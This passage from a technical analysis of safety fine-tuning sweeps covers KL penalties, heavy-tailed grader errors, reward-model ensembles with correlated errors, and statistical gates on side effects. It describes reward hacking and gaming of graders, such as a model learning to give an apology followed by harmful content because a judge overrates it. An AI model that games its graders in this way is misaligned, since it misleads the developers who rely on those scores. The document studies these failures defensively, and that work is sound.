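where λ is the price of each nat. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations often estimate the divergence from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token. They spread the penalty across the tokens and usually add the score at the end of the response.

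The model that maximizes this objective is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for s(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z − λ × KL(p ‖ p*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when p = p*.

Suppose a judge scores responses to a harmful request from 0 to 2. It gives 0 to open compliance, 1 to a plain refusal, and 2 to an elaborate apology followed by the harmful content. True quality is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the other two.

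| | Starting model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Open compliance | 58% | 32% | 1% |
| Apology, then harmful content | 2% | 8% | 73% |
| Average score | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| Average true quality | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.17 nats | 2.47 nats |

With the stronger penalty, training mostly replaces open compliance with refusal, and the model improves. With the weaker one, the response the judge overrates becomes dominant, and the model ends up worse than it started. True quality peaks at 0.65 when λ is about 0.59, but the judge's score keeps rising as λ falls.

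No value of λ corrects the judge's mistake. Training multiplies the odds of the overrated response relative to the refusal by exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 0.25. A stronger penalty shrinks both this harmful shift and the useful shift from compliance to refusal.

### What the penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a proxy reward model of the same size. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. At a given divergence from the initial model, it raised the proxy's score but didn't measurably change the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. For this reason, the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

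They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also implicitly penalizes moving far from a recent version of the model, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting point. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, and they don't know why.

If the wider gap also appears with other graders, a recipe in a sweep that uses a KL penalty could outscore one that doesn't at the same divergence, even though it is no better.

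### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence if the scores are *heavy-tailed*. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the extreme scores come from grader error, true quality need not improve at all.

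Their proof takes all the outputs with an error above some large t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Each of these outputs adds more than t to the total, so the average error rises by at least about c. The cost is roughly

(c/t) × ln(c / (t × P(error > t))) nats.

For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the model gives a 1% probability to outputs that used to occur once in a billion responses. This raises the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the same rise needs a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence would be about ct/2 nats, which grows with t.

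Heavy-tailed scores make Z infinite for every λ in the formula for p*, so no model maximizes the penalized objective. The bound of σ√(2K) on the average error also does not apply, because no finite σ satisfies its sub-Gaussian condition.

Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-divergence models in their proof are only one kind of high-scoring model. Which kind a run produces depends on the training, and they think it is more likely that the score and the divergence both grow. This failure also can't happen when the score is bounded. Most safety graders return a pass or fail, or a number on a fixed scale, so the heavy-tail result applies mainly to recipes that train on a reward model's raw output.

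### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues also proved that true quality rises without limit as λ approaches zero if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper bound. In the three-response example, the errors are bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but a weak penalty still makes the model worse. The judge's only error favours a response of the lowest quality, so error and quality are not independent.

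A grader can also fail when it is right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and makes unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses that the grader overrated, so selecting for higher and higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

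*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case for best-of-N sampling. If scoring errors are normally distributed and have the largest variance where true quality is lowest, a large enough N produces worse results than choosing at random. In one of the paper's simulations, best-of-N failed even though the scores ranked pairs of responses correctly up to 83% of the time. A safety judge could behave this way if it grades refusals consistently but unusual harmful responses erratically.

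### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

The evidence so far suggests that heavy tails are uncommon in reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

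Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The researchers could not search every sequence, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

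If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because error and quality were not independent. But they allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that Gao and colleagues' own reward models may have had them.

Gui and colleagues looked for the consequences of bad tails instead. They checked whether best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, using public data with 32 responses per prompt that covered five tasks and 65 combinations of task and reward model. This happened rarely, and only in code generation.

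These results provide little evidence about outputs rarer than about one in 32. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ, so no finite set of responses can rule out a decline at larger N. In a separate test with 256 answers per maths problem, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. When the same model was also given the questions, there was no statistically supported decline.

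### Chi-squared divergence and other alternatives

KL divergence gives little weight to rare outputs, even when they have become much more likely. It averages ln(p/p₀) over the new model's outputs, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely enters the average as ln 1,000, or 6.9. *Chi-squared divergence* (χ²) averages p/p₀ − 1 instead, so the same response enters as 999. In the power-law example, raising t from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers KL from 0.15 to 0.002 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 10 million.

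Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to derive a guarantee that does not require independent errors. Let r be the correlation between score and true quality on the starting model's outputs, and measure both in standard deviations. The score then equals r times quality, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new model can raise the average of this error by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

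gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

In the three-response example, the judge's correlation with quality is 0.85. At λ = 1, χ² is 0.40, and the formula guarantees that average quality rises by at least 0.16. It actually rises by 0.20. At λ = 0.25, χ² is 25.6, and the formula allows average quality to fall by up to 0.136. It actually falls by 0.134.

The guarantee is useful only for small changes, because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1. At a KL of 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, so the gain measured by a judge with a correlation of 0.9 would have to be about 65 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The developer also needs human labels on the starting model's outputs to estimate r.

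Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties in reinforcement learning on a language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength, the median over five seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². A penalty can therefore prevent a collapse, but early stopping might have worked as well, since the comparison is with an unpenalized run. The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so the experiment doesn't show that χ² works better for language models. The reported results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't observe.

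Their other experiments are more relevant to agents that act over many steps. A KL penalty on individual actions failed to improve a simulated insulin controller, because slightly lower doses at each step eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the states the controller reached worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a single chatbot response, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or talks over many turns.

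*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL. Rényi divergence is a family that includes KL as a limiting case and ln(1 + χ²) as its order-2 member. The paper proves that limiting it keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit fails. In the experiments, higher-order versions reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did. The researchers created the heavy tails or induced them by attacking the reward model, so the results support using Rényi divergence but don't show that it is needed for ordinary graders.

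*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features inside the reward model are unusual compared with those of responses from the fine-tuned starting model. This requires access to the grader's internals, and it would probably miss a harmful response whose features look like those of a normal refusal.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead looks for exploits in the model's outputs during training and adds a penalty for each one, so it can only penalize exploits that have already appeared. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking and hardly changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.48%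 to 78.61%.

### Why a penalty in each run does not limit the sweep

The penalty strength λ is a hyperparameter of the recipe, so it can end up being selected by the grader's scores. Suppose a sweep trains the three-response model at several values of λ and ranks the results with the same judge. The average score of p* never falls as λ falls, because its derivative with respect to 1/λ is the variance of the score. The weakest penalty in the sweep will therefore be selected, unless chance or a gate changes the result. If the sweep covers λ values of 1, 0.59 and 0.25, the selected value would be 0.25, the only one of the three that makes the model worse.

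Some training software adjusts λ automatically to keep the divergence near a target. In that case, ranking the runs by grader score can determine which target is selected. Ranking them with a different grader from the one used in training weakens the effect, to the extent that the two graders' errors differ.

A hard limit on every finished model's divergence from the starting model would give some protection, because it limits how common a misjudged output can become. If the starting model produces such an output 2% of the time, a model within 0.1 nats of it can produce that output up to about 11% of the time. The maximum rises to 27% at 0.5 nats and 43% at 1 nat, and at 3.9 nats the model can produce it every time. Most recipes within a limit of 0.5 nats may stay near 2%, but the sweep will favour any that approach 27%. A KL limit also doesn't prevent a recipe from being chosen because it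 scored well by chance on the selection set.

These divergences are small compared with those that harmless changes can cause. A change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 15 nats over a 300-token response. A KL limit loose enough to allow such changes would also allow the small, targeted changes that Gao and colleagues warn about.

Averaging KL divergence over prompts can hide a large change in behavior if it affects only a few of them. If a model goes from apologizing on 5% of harmful requests to apologizing on 95%, the divergence on those requests is at least 2.65 nats. If harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else changes, the average may be only 0.027 nats.

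Many recipes have no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,601 recipes, of which 56% used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. About 63% of the recipes included something to preserve the model's general abilities, either a KL penalty or a replayed sample of ordinary instruction data. That figure combines the two, and replayed data does little to limit how the model responds to harmful requests. The other 37% had neither, though some may have used DPO, which has a KL constraint built into its loss. About 24% of all the recipes used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's hidden states.

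The winning deception recipe, for example, had no KL term. It limited changes to the model only indirectly, through its small set of added weights and the model's own answers to neutral questions.

### KL divergence as a training target

A KL penalty limits how far the rest of a recipe's loss moves the model from its starting point, but in *self-distillation* the KL term itself moves the model. A frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher, and training minimizes the divergence between the teacher's answers and those of the model being trained. A recipe meant to reduce sycophancy might show the teacher a question by itself and show the trained model the same question with the user's mistaken opinion attached. Minimizing the divergence then teaches the model to answer as if the opinion were absent.

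Chen and colleagues reran their sycophancy search on Qwen3.5-2B with restrictions on what recipes could use. Each search proposed at least 150 recipes.

| What recipes could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

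Adding the KL term raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7%. In that search, 151 recipes passed the capability checks, and 127 of them, including the winner, used a KL objective. In the unrestricted search, 74% of recipes used activation steering, often to make the teacher less sycophantic before training the model to imitate it. The winner of that search did so too.

This is weak evidence for self-distillation in particular. The KL search allowed either a self-distillation term or a penalty that keeps the model near its frozen copy, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Each restriction also had only one run, and sycophancy searches on this model vary a lot from run to run.

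The scoring rule also magnified the difference. The KL winner closed 12.9% of the gap on the hardest benchmark, while the winner without a KL term closed 1.1%, and a geometric mean weights such a change heavily. Chen and colleagues didn't test these winners on the held-out benchmark, so the result shows only what helped the search raise its own score.

### Measuring how far finished models have moved

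The loss function doesn't show how far a model has moved, so the developer should measure each finished model's divergence from the starting model directly. This works for fine-tuned, edited and steered models, provided the two models use the same vocabulary and any steering is switched on during the measurement.

The developer samples responses from the finished model to a fixed set of prompts, without filtering or changing the temperature. For each response, the developer subtracts the starting model's log-probability from the finished model's. The average difference estimates the KL divergence in nats per response. The responses need to come from the finished model because the starting model may rarely produce the new kinds of output. Summing the full divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over every position in a response gives a less noisy estimate.

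The developer should report results separately for harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks. Longer responses can accumulate more divergence, so the developer should also record divergence per token, in nats. A few responses may account for most of the total divergence, and those are worth reading.

The most useful plot shows each model's divergence on the horizontal axis and its gain over the starting model on the vertical axis, with separate points for the selection score and a held-out score. If the selection score keeps rising with divergence while the held-out score levels off or falls, the recipes are probably overoptimizing. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL, so supervised fine-tuning, preference training and steering should each have their own plot. The developer should also inspect low-divergence models with a large gain in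 selection score but little held-out gain, since a small change aimed at a blind spot would produce this pattern.

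## Combining several graders and limiting side effects

A KL limit restricts how far training can push a model towards outputs that the grader misjudges, but it doesn't make the grader more accurate. A developer can instead score each recipe with several graders, hoping that they make different mistakes. Adding benchmarks makes it harder for a recipe to win with a narrow fix, and gates reject recipes that improve safety by damaging something else. How much these methods help depends mainly on how independent the graders' errors are and how precisely the gates measure side effects.

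### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the graders' scores. A more cautious one takes the minimum, so that a recipe does well only if every grader rates it highly. A third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the scores.

In this invented example, three graders score three recipes. Recipe B fools two of them and recipe C fools all three.

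| Recipe | True quality | Graders' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 80, 78, 76 | 78 | 76 | 76.4 |
| B | 60 | 95, 93, 58 | 82 | 58 | 65.0 |
| C | 60 | 93, 92, 91 | 92 | 91 | 91.2 |

If the sweep contains only A and B, the mean picks B and the other two rules correctly pick A. If the sweep also contains C, every rule picks C because the graders overrate it. An error that several graders share is called a *common error*, and averaging can't remove it.

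Taking the minimum of the graders' scores makes sense only if the graders use the same scale. If one grader is 20 points stricter than the others on every recipe, the minimum is nearly always that grader's score, and the others rarely affect it. Subtracting each grader's average over all the recipes from its scores removes this difference.

The result also depends on whether the developer takes the minimum for each response or for each recipe's average. If two graders each flag 10% of responses but never the same ones, a recipe scores 80% when both graders must pass each response, and 90% when the developer takes the lower of the two averages. The per-response rule catches harmful responses that only one grader recognises, but it also adds to the false alarms. Suppose each grader misses 10% of harmful responses, and the misses have a correlation of 0.4. Both graders then miss 0.1² + 0.4 ×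 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.6%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. If false alarms have the same rate and correlation, the rule flags 15.4% of harmless responses.

A fourth method averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. In its review of earlier work on reward hacking, *UMM-RM* (2025) says this method improves reliability on outputs unlike the training data. The models must share the same architecture, so the method can't combine a phrase list with a language-model judge.

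### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

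With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by up to about 75% with mislabelled data. In this range, taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

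These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The gold model produced the preference labels, so any labelling errors were random, and the data contained no consistent bias for all five reward models to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion.

Researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. Reward models with different pretraining seeds scored those outputs well below the selecting model's score, while those with the same pretraining still scored them too high. Ensembles whose members had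 different pretraining seeds beat ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models.

None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Models optimized for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those optimized for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In each case, the ensemble's members shared the error. For a sweep, this suggests that running one judge several times, or fine-tuning it with several seeds, produces a weak ensemble. The studies of weight averaging that Eisenstein and colleagues cite have the same limitation, because they combined only models with shared pretraining.

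Evidence is mixed on the best rule for combining graders' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score worked worse than taking the mean, taking the median or penalizing disagreement, whereas *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favored the minimum.

### The effective number of graders

Suppose J graders make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

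(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

Independent graders would give σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent graders, which is its *effective number*. Four graders with ρ = 0.6 are worth 4/2.8, or about 1.4. Nine graders with ρ = 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about 2.0. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of graders with ρ = 0.6 is worth more than about 1.7.

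The table applies this to the earlier sweep of 150 recipes with unlimited prompts, where true quality and each grader's blind-spot error both have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Graders averaged | Effective number | Winner's measured score | Winner's true quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 77.5% | 73.7% | 3.7 points |
| Four, ρ = 0.6 | 1.4 | 76.9% | 74.1% | 2.8 points |
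| Unlimited, ρ = 0.6 | 1.7 | 76.7% | 74.2% | 2.5 points |
| Four, independent | 4 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 1.2 points |

Four independent graders would remove about two thirds of the inflation, but four correlated ones remove only a quarter. Adding more graders of the same kind achieves little beyond that, but adding one whose errors are less correlated with the rest can still help.

A panel of graders can improve even when its effective number falls. If a developer replaces four graders with more accurate ones, σ might fall from 3 points to 2 while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The effective number falls from 1.8 to 1.4, but the standard deviation of the average error also falls, from 2.2 points to 1.7, so the new panel is better.

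### How correlated model judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, ρ was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, ρ was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99.

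On the main task, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Without reliable labels, however, a developer can't tell which judge is best, so a panel still protects against choosing a poor one.

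Agreement among all the judges was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent. A developer who sends only disputed responses to human reviewers would miss every error the judges all share.

Using several model families helped surprisingly little. Judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. More elaborate voting methods also made little difference, and those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges.

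Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. That estimate assumes that any added judge is as correlated with the others as these nine are, and a grader that works differently, such as a rule that checks facts, might be less correlated.

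*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, based on a study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. The 60% isn't a value of ρ, and it has no equivalent for pass-or-fail graders, since two wrong verdicts on the same response always match.

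The study also shows how shared errors distort grading. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, it marked other models' answers correct when they shared its mistakes. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider.

A developer can't use Kohli's correlation of 0.391 directly in the sweep formula, because it describes errors on single items, while a sweep depends on errors in each recipe's average score. The correlation across recipes could be higher, because averaging over prompts removes chance mistakes but not a preference the graders share for one recipe's style. It could be lower if the graders prefer different styles.

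The developer can measure the correlation between graders' errors directly by repeating the earlier comparison with human labels for every grader and correlating the errors across recipes. Five recipes are too few for this, since an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.97. With so little data, assuming a high correlation is safer than relying on the estimate.

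### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that looking for recipes on which a panel's graders disagree can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If every grader gives apologetic responses 10 points too many, the scores are exactly what accurate graders would give if those responses really were 10 points better. Nothing computed from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs outside evidence such as human labels.

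If each grader's error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an independent part with variance U, the average score of J graders has an error variance of C + U/J. The expected variance of the scores around their mean is U × (J − 1)/J. The error variance of the average matters for selection, but the graders' disagreement shows only the variance around the mean, which does not depend on C.

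| Shared variance C | Independent variance U | Disagreement among four graders | Error variance of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 6.75 | 3.25 |

The graders in the second panel disagree with each other nine times as much, but the panel has only about a third of the error variance. This also explains why a disagreement penalty did not help with recipe C in the first table.

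Afrin and Shihab also derive a slightly looser version of the earlier bound on a winner's expected error, √(2v ln N) for N candidates, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Since v is σ² divided by the effective number of graders, a panel worth 1.43 graders choosing among 150 recipes has the same bound as one grader choosing among 150^(1/1.43), or about 33. For the nine-grader panel with ρ = 0.44, the equivalent is about 12 recipes. These equivalents apply only to inflation, since a sweep of 33 recipes would usually find a worse winner than a sweep of 150.

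Their main experiment used five reward models and 320 school maths problems. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, generated up to 32 answers to each problem, and a rule could check each final answer. The researchers tested every possible panel, from single reward models to all five, on 120 problems they had not used to set the weights. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

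No other rule clearly beat the plain mean at picking correct answers. The rules that did better were ahead by 0.8 points, or one problem out of 120. Using only the reward model that had looked best beforehand was 2.5 points worse than using the plain mean, a difference that chance could explain. That model's scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers more than the mean scores did.

This is limited evidence about safety graders because it comes from one task and one small generator. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to pick, so small differences between rules would be hard to detect. The results still support starting with the mean, since more complicated weights have not yet shown a benefit.

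An earlier test by Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four models was worth about 1.5 independent graders, but it measured quality with another learned model. Any error in that reference model appears in every grader's measured error, so it is indistinguishable from an error the graders share. Suppose the graders' true errors have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, so their correlation ρ is 0.25 and four graders are worth 2.3 independent ones. If the reference has independent errors with a variance of 2, the measured variance and covariance rise to 6 and 3, so ρ appears to be 0.5 and the panel appears to be worth only 1.6. Noisy human labels used as the reference have the same effect.

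Two references with independent errors would solve this. The developer measures one grader's error against the first reference and the other's against the second, so the references' errors cancel on average in the covariance. The method worked in simulations, but two language models used as references are unlikely to have independent errors.

Afrin and Shihab also proposed a certificate that uses labelled pairs of responses to guarantee a limit on the winner's error. On the maths task, the guarantee was valid but never ruled out any error that the scoring scale allowed. With 80 pairs, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

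### Combining benchmarks into one score

Graders that score the same outputs for the same property estimate a single quantity, so it makes sense to average them. Benchmarks often measure different behaviours, and a large gain on one may not make up for no gain on another. A recipe that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks has the same arithmetic mean, 0.6, as a recipe that closes 0.6 on all three, but its geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.

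Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean to reward recipes that improve every benchmark. Their jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways, and they wanted a recipe to resist all three. Their single-benchmark searches show why, because the winning recipes brought only narrow improvements.

For later searches on larger models, they scored ten kinds of behaviour at once. The untrained models already did well on most of these, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero because one behaviour had little room to improve. So they took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of behaviours that improved. The last column of the table shows this coverage-weighted rule applied to three benchmarks.

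| Gap closed on each benchmark | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coverage-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second and fourth rows show how much luck on the weakest benchmark can change a geometric mean. On the hallucination benchmark discussed earlier, about one standard error of luck would raise a recipe's score from 0 to 0.40.

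The coverage-weighted rule has a different flaw, since a small improvement can lower the score. In the table, improving the third benchmark from 0 to 0.01 cuts the score from 0.60 to 0.20. With ten behaviours, nine of which close 20% of their gaps, improving the tenth lowers the score if it closes less than about 7% of its gap. The rule also treats a behaviour that got worse the same as one that didn't change. In the search on GLM-4-32B, 135 of 340 recipes made the model worse at withholding harmful help, but the gate against such declines rejected only two recipes because it required a statistically significant drop. The winning recipe improved all ten behaviours, so these flaws don't explain its high score.

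A developer who wants every benchmark to improve could make that a separate requirement and rank the recipes that meet it by their arithmetic mean across benchmarks. Each benchmark then needs enough prompts to measure the required improvement.

### Gates have errors too

A gate compares a noisy measurement with a limit, so it can pass a harmful recipe or reject a good one. In the main searches, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge with 300 MMLU questions, mathematics with 200 GSM8K problems, and instruction-following with 200 IFEval prompts. A recipe failed only if its 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

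That rule is lenient. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points on either side, so the intervals overlap until the score has dropped by about 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the gate can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

Instruction-following fell for all ten reported recipes, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, but every recipe passed the gate because no single fall was big enough to fail it. If there were no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because the recipes shared prompts and some shared a starting model. Even so, falls this large and consistent suggest a real decline.

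A gate can also miss side effects that its test doesn't cover. The instruction-following test checked 20 of IFEval's 25 instruction types, so it would miss damage confined to the other five. A gate on refusals of harmless requests can pass a model that gives vague, useless answers if the gate's classifier detects only refusals. In the larger searches, the same judge rated safety and over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations, so the gate might miss refusals that occur in ordinary use.

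### Lucky passes in a large sweep

Testing many recipes makes it likely that some harmful ones will pass. Suppose a gate rejects any recipe with a measured drop of more than 12 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 3.2 points. A recipe with a true drop of 15 points passes 17% of the time. If a sweep contains 20 such recipes, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. The measured drop among those that pass will average about 10 points, which understates the true side effect by about 5 points.

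This matters most when recipes with worse side effects also get higher safety scores, as the single-benchmark searches showed for over-refusal. The sweep then picks the highest scorer among the recipes that passed, and that recipe's true side effects are likely to be near or over the limit.

The two larger searches ended very close to their limits. Their judge rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and a recipe passed if the lower end of its confidence interval was at or below the limit.

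| Model | Limit | Winner's over-refusal rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 1.024 | 1.047 | 1.024 to 1.071 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.004 to 1.030 |

Both winners' over-refusal ratings exceeded the limit, and they passed only because of measurement uncertainty. In the GLM search, every recipe that scored higher than the winner failed the over-refusal gate, including one with a safety score of 48.0 compared with the winner's 21.6. The excess is small on a 10-point scale, so the winners may still be usable. But their passes are weak evidence that over-refusal didn't increase, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the measurement noise in the second case.

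### Setting the margin and the sample size

A lenient gate passes a recipe unless there is strong evidence of damage, so the fewer prompts it uses, the more damage it allows. A gate can instead require evidence that the damage is small. The developer chooses a margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable in use, and passes a recipe only if the upper confidence limit on its drop is below that margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

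Both models should answer the same prompts. If they get different results on a fraction d of n prompts, the standard error of a small drop is about √(d/n). With d = 0.2, that is 3.2 points for 200 prompts and 2.0 points for 500. The table compares a lenient gate, which allows measured drops of up to 12 points on 200 prompts, with a non-inferiority gate, which uses a 5-point margin and 500 prompts.

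| True drop | Chance of passing the lenient gate | Chance of passing the non-inferiority gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | nearly 100% | 80% |
| 2 points | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 5 points | 99% | 5% |
| 10 points | 74% | nearly 0% |
| 15 points | 17% | nearly 0% |

The stricter gate rejects one in five harmless recipes. With only 200 prompts it would reject more than half of them, because a recipe would have to score slightly above the starting model to pass. The number of prompts required is about

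n = (a + b)² × d / (margin − true drop)²,

where the true drop is that of a recipe the developer still wants to pass. The constant a is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a recipe whose drop equals the margin, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing the acceptable one. The developer can estimate d from a few earlier recipes.

To limit how many recipes in a sweep pass by chance, the developer can divide the 5% by the number of recipes tested, which raises the value of a. The next table lists the number of prompts needed for each recipe when d = 0.2 and the acceptable recipe has no true drop.

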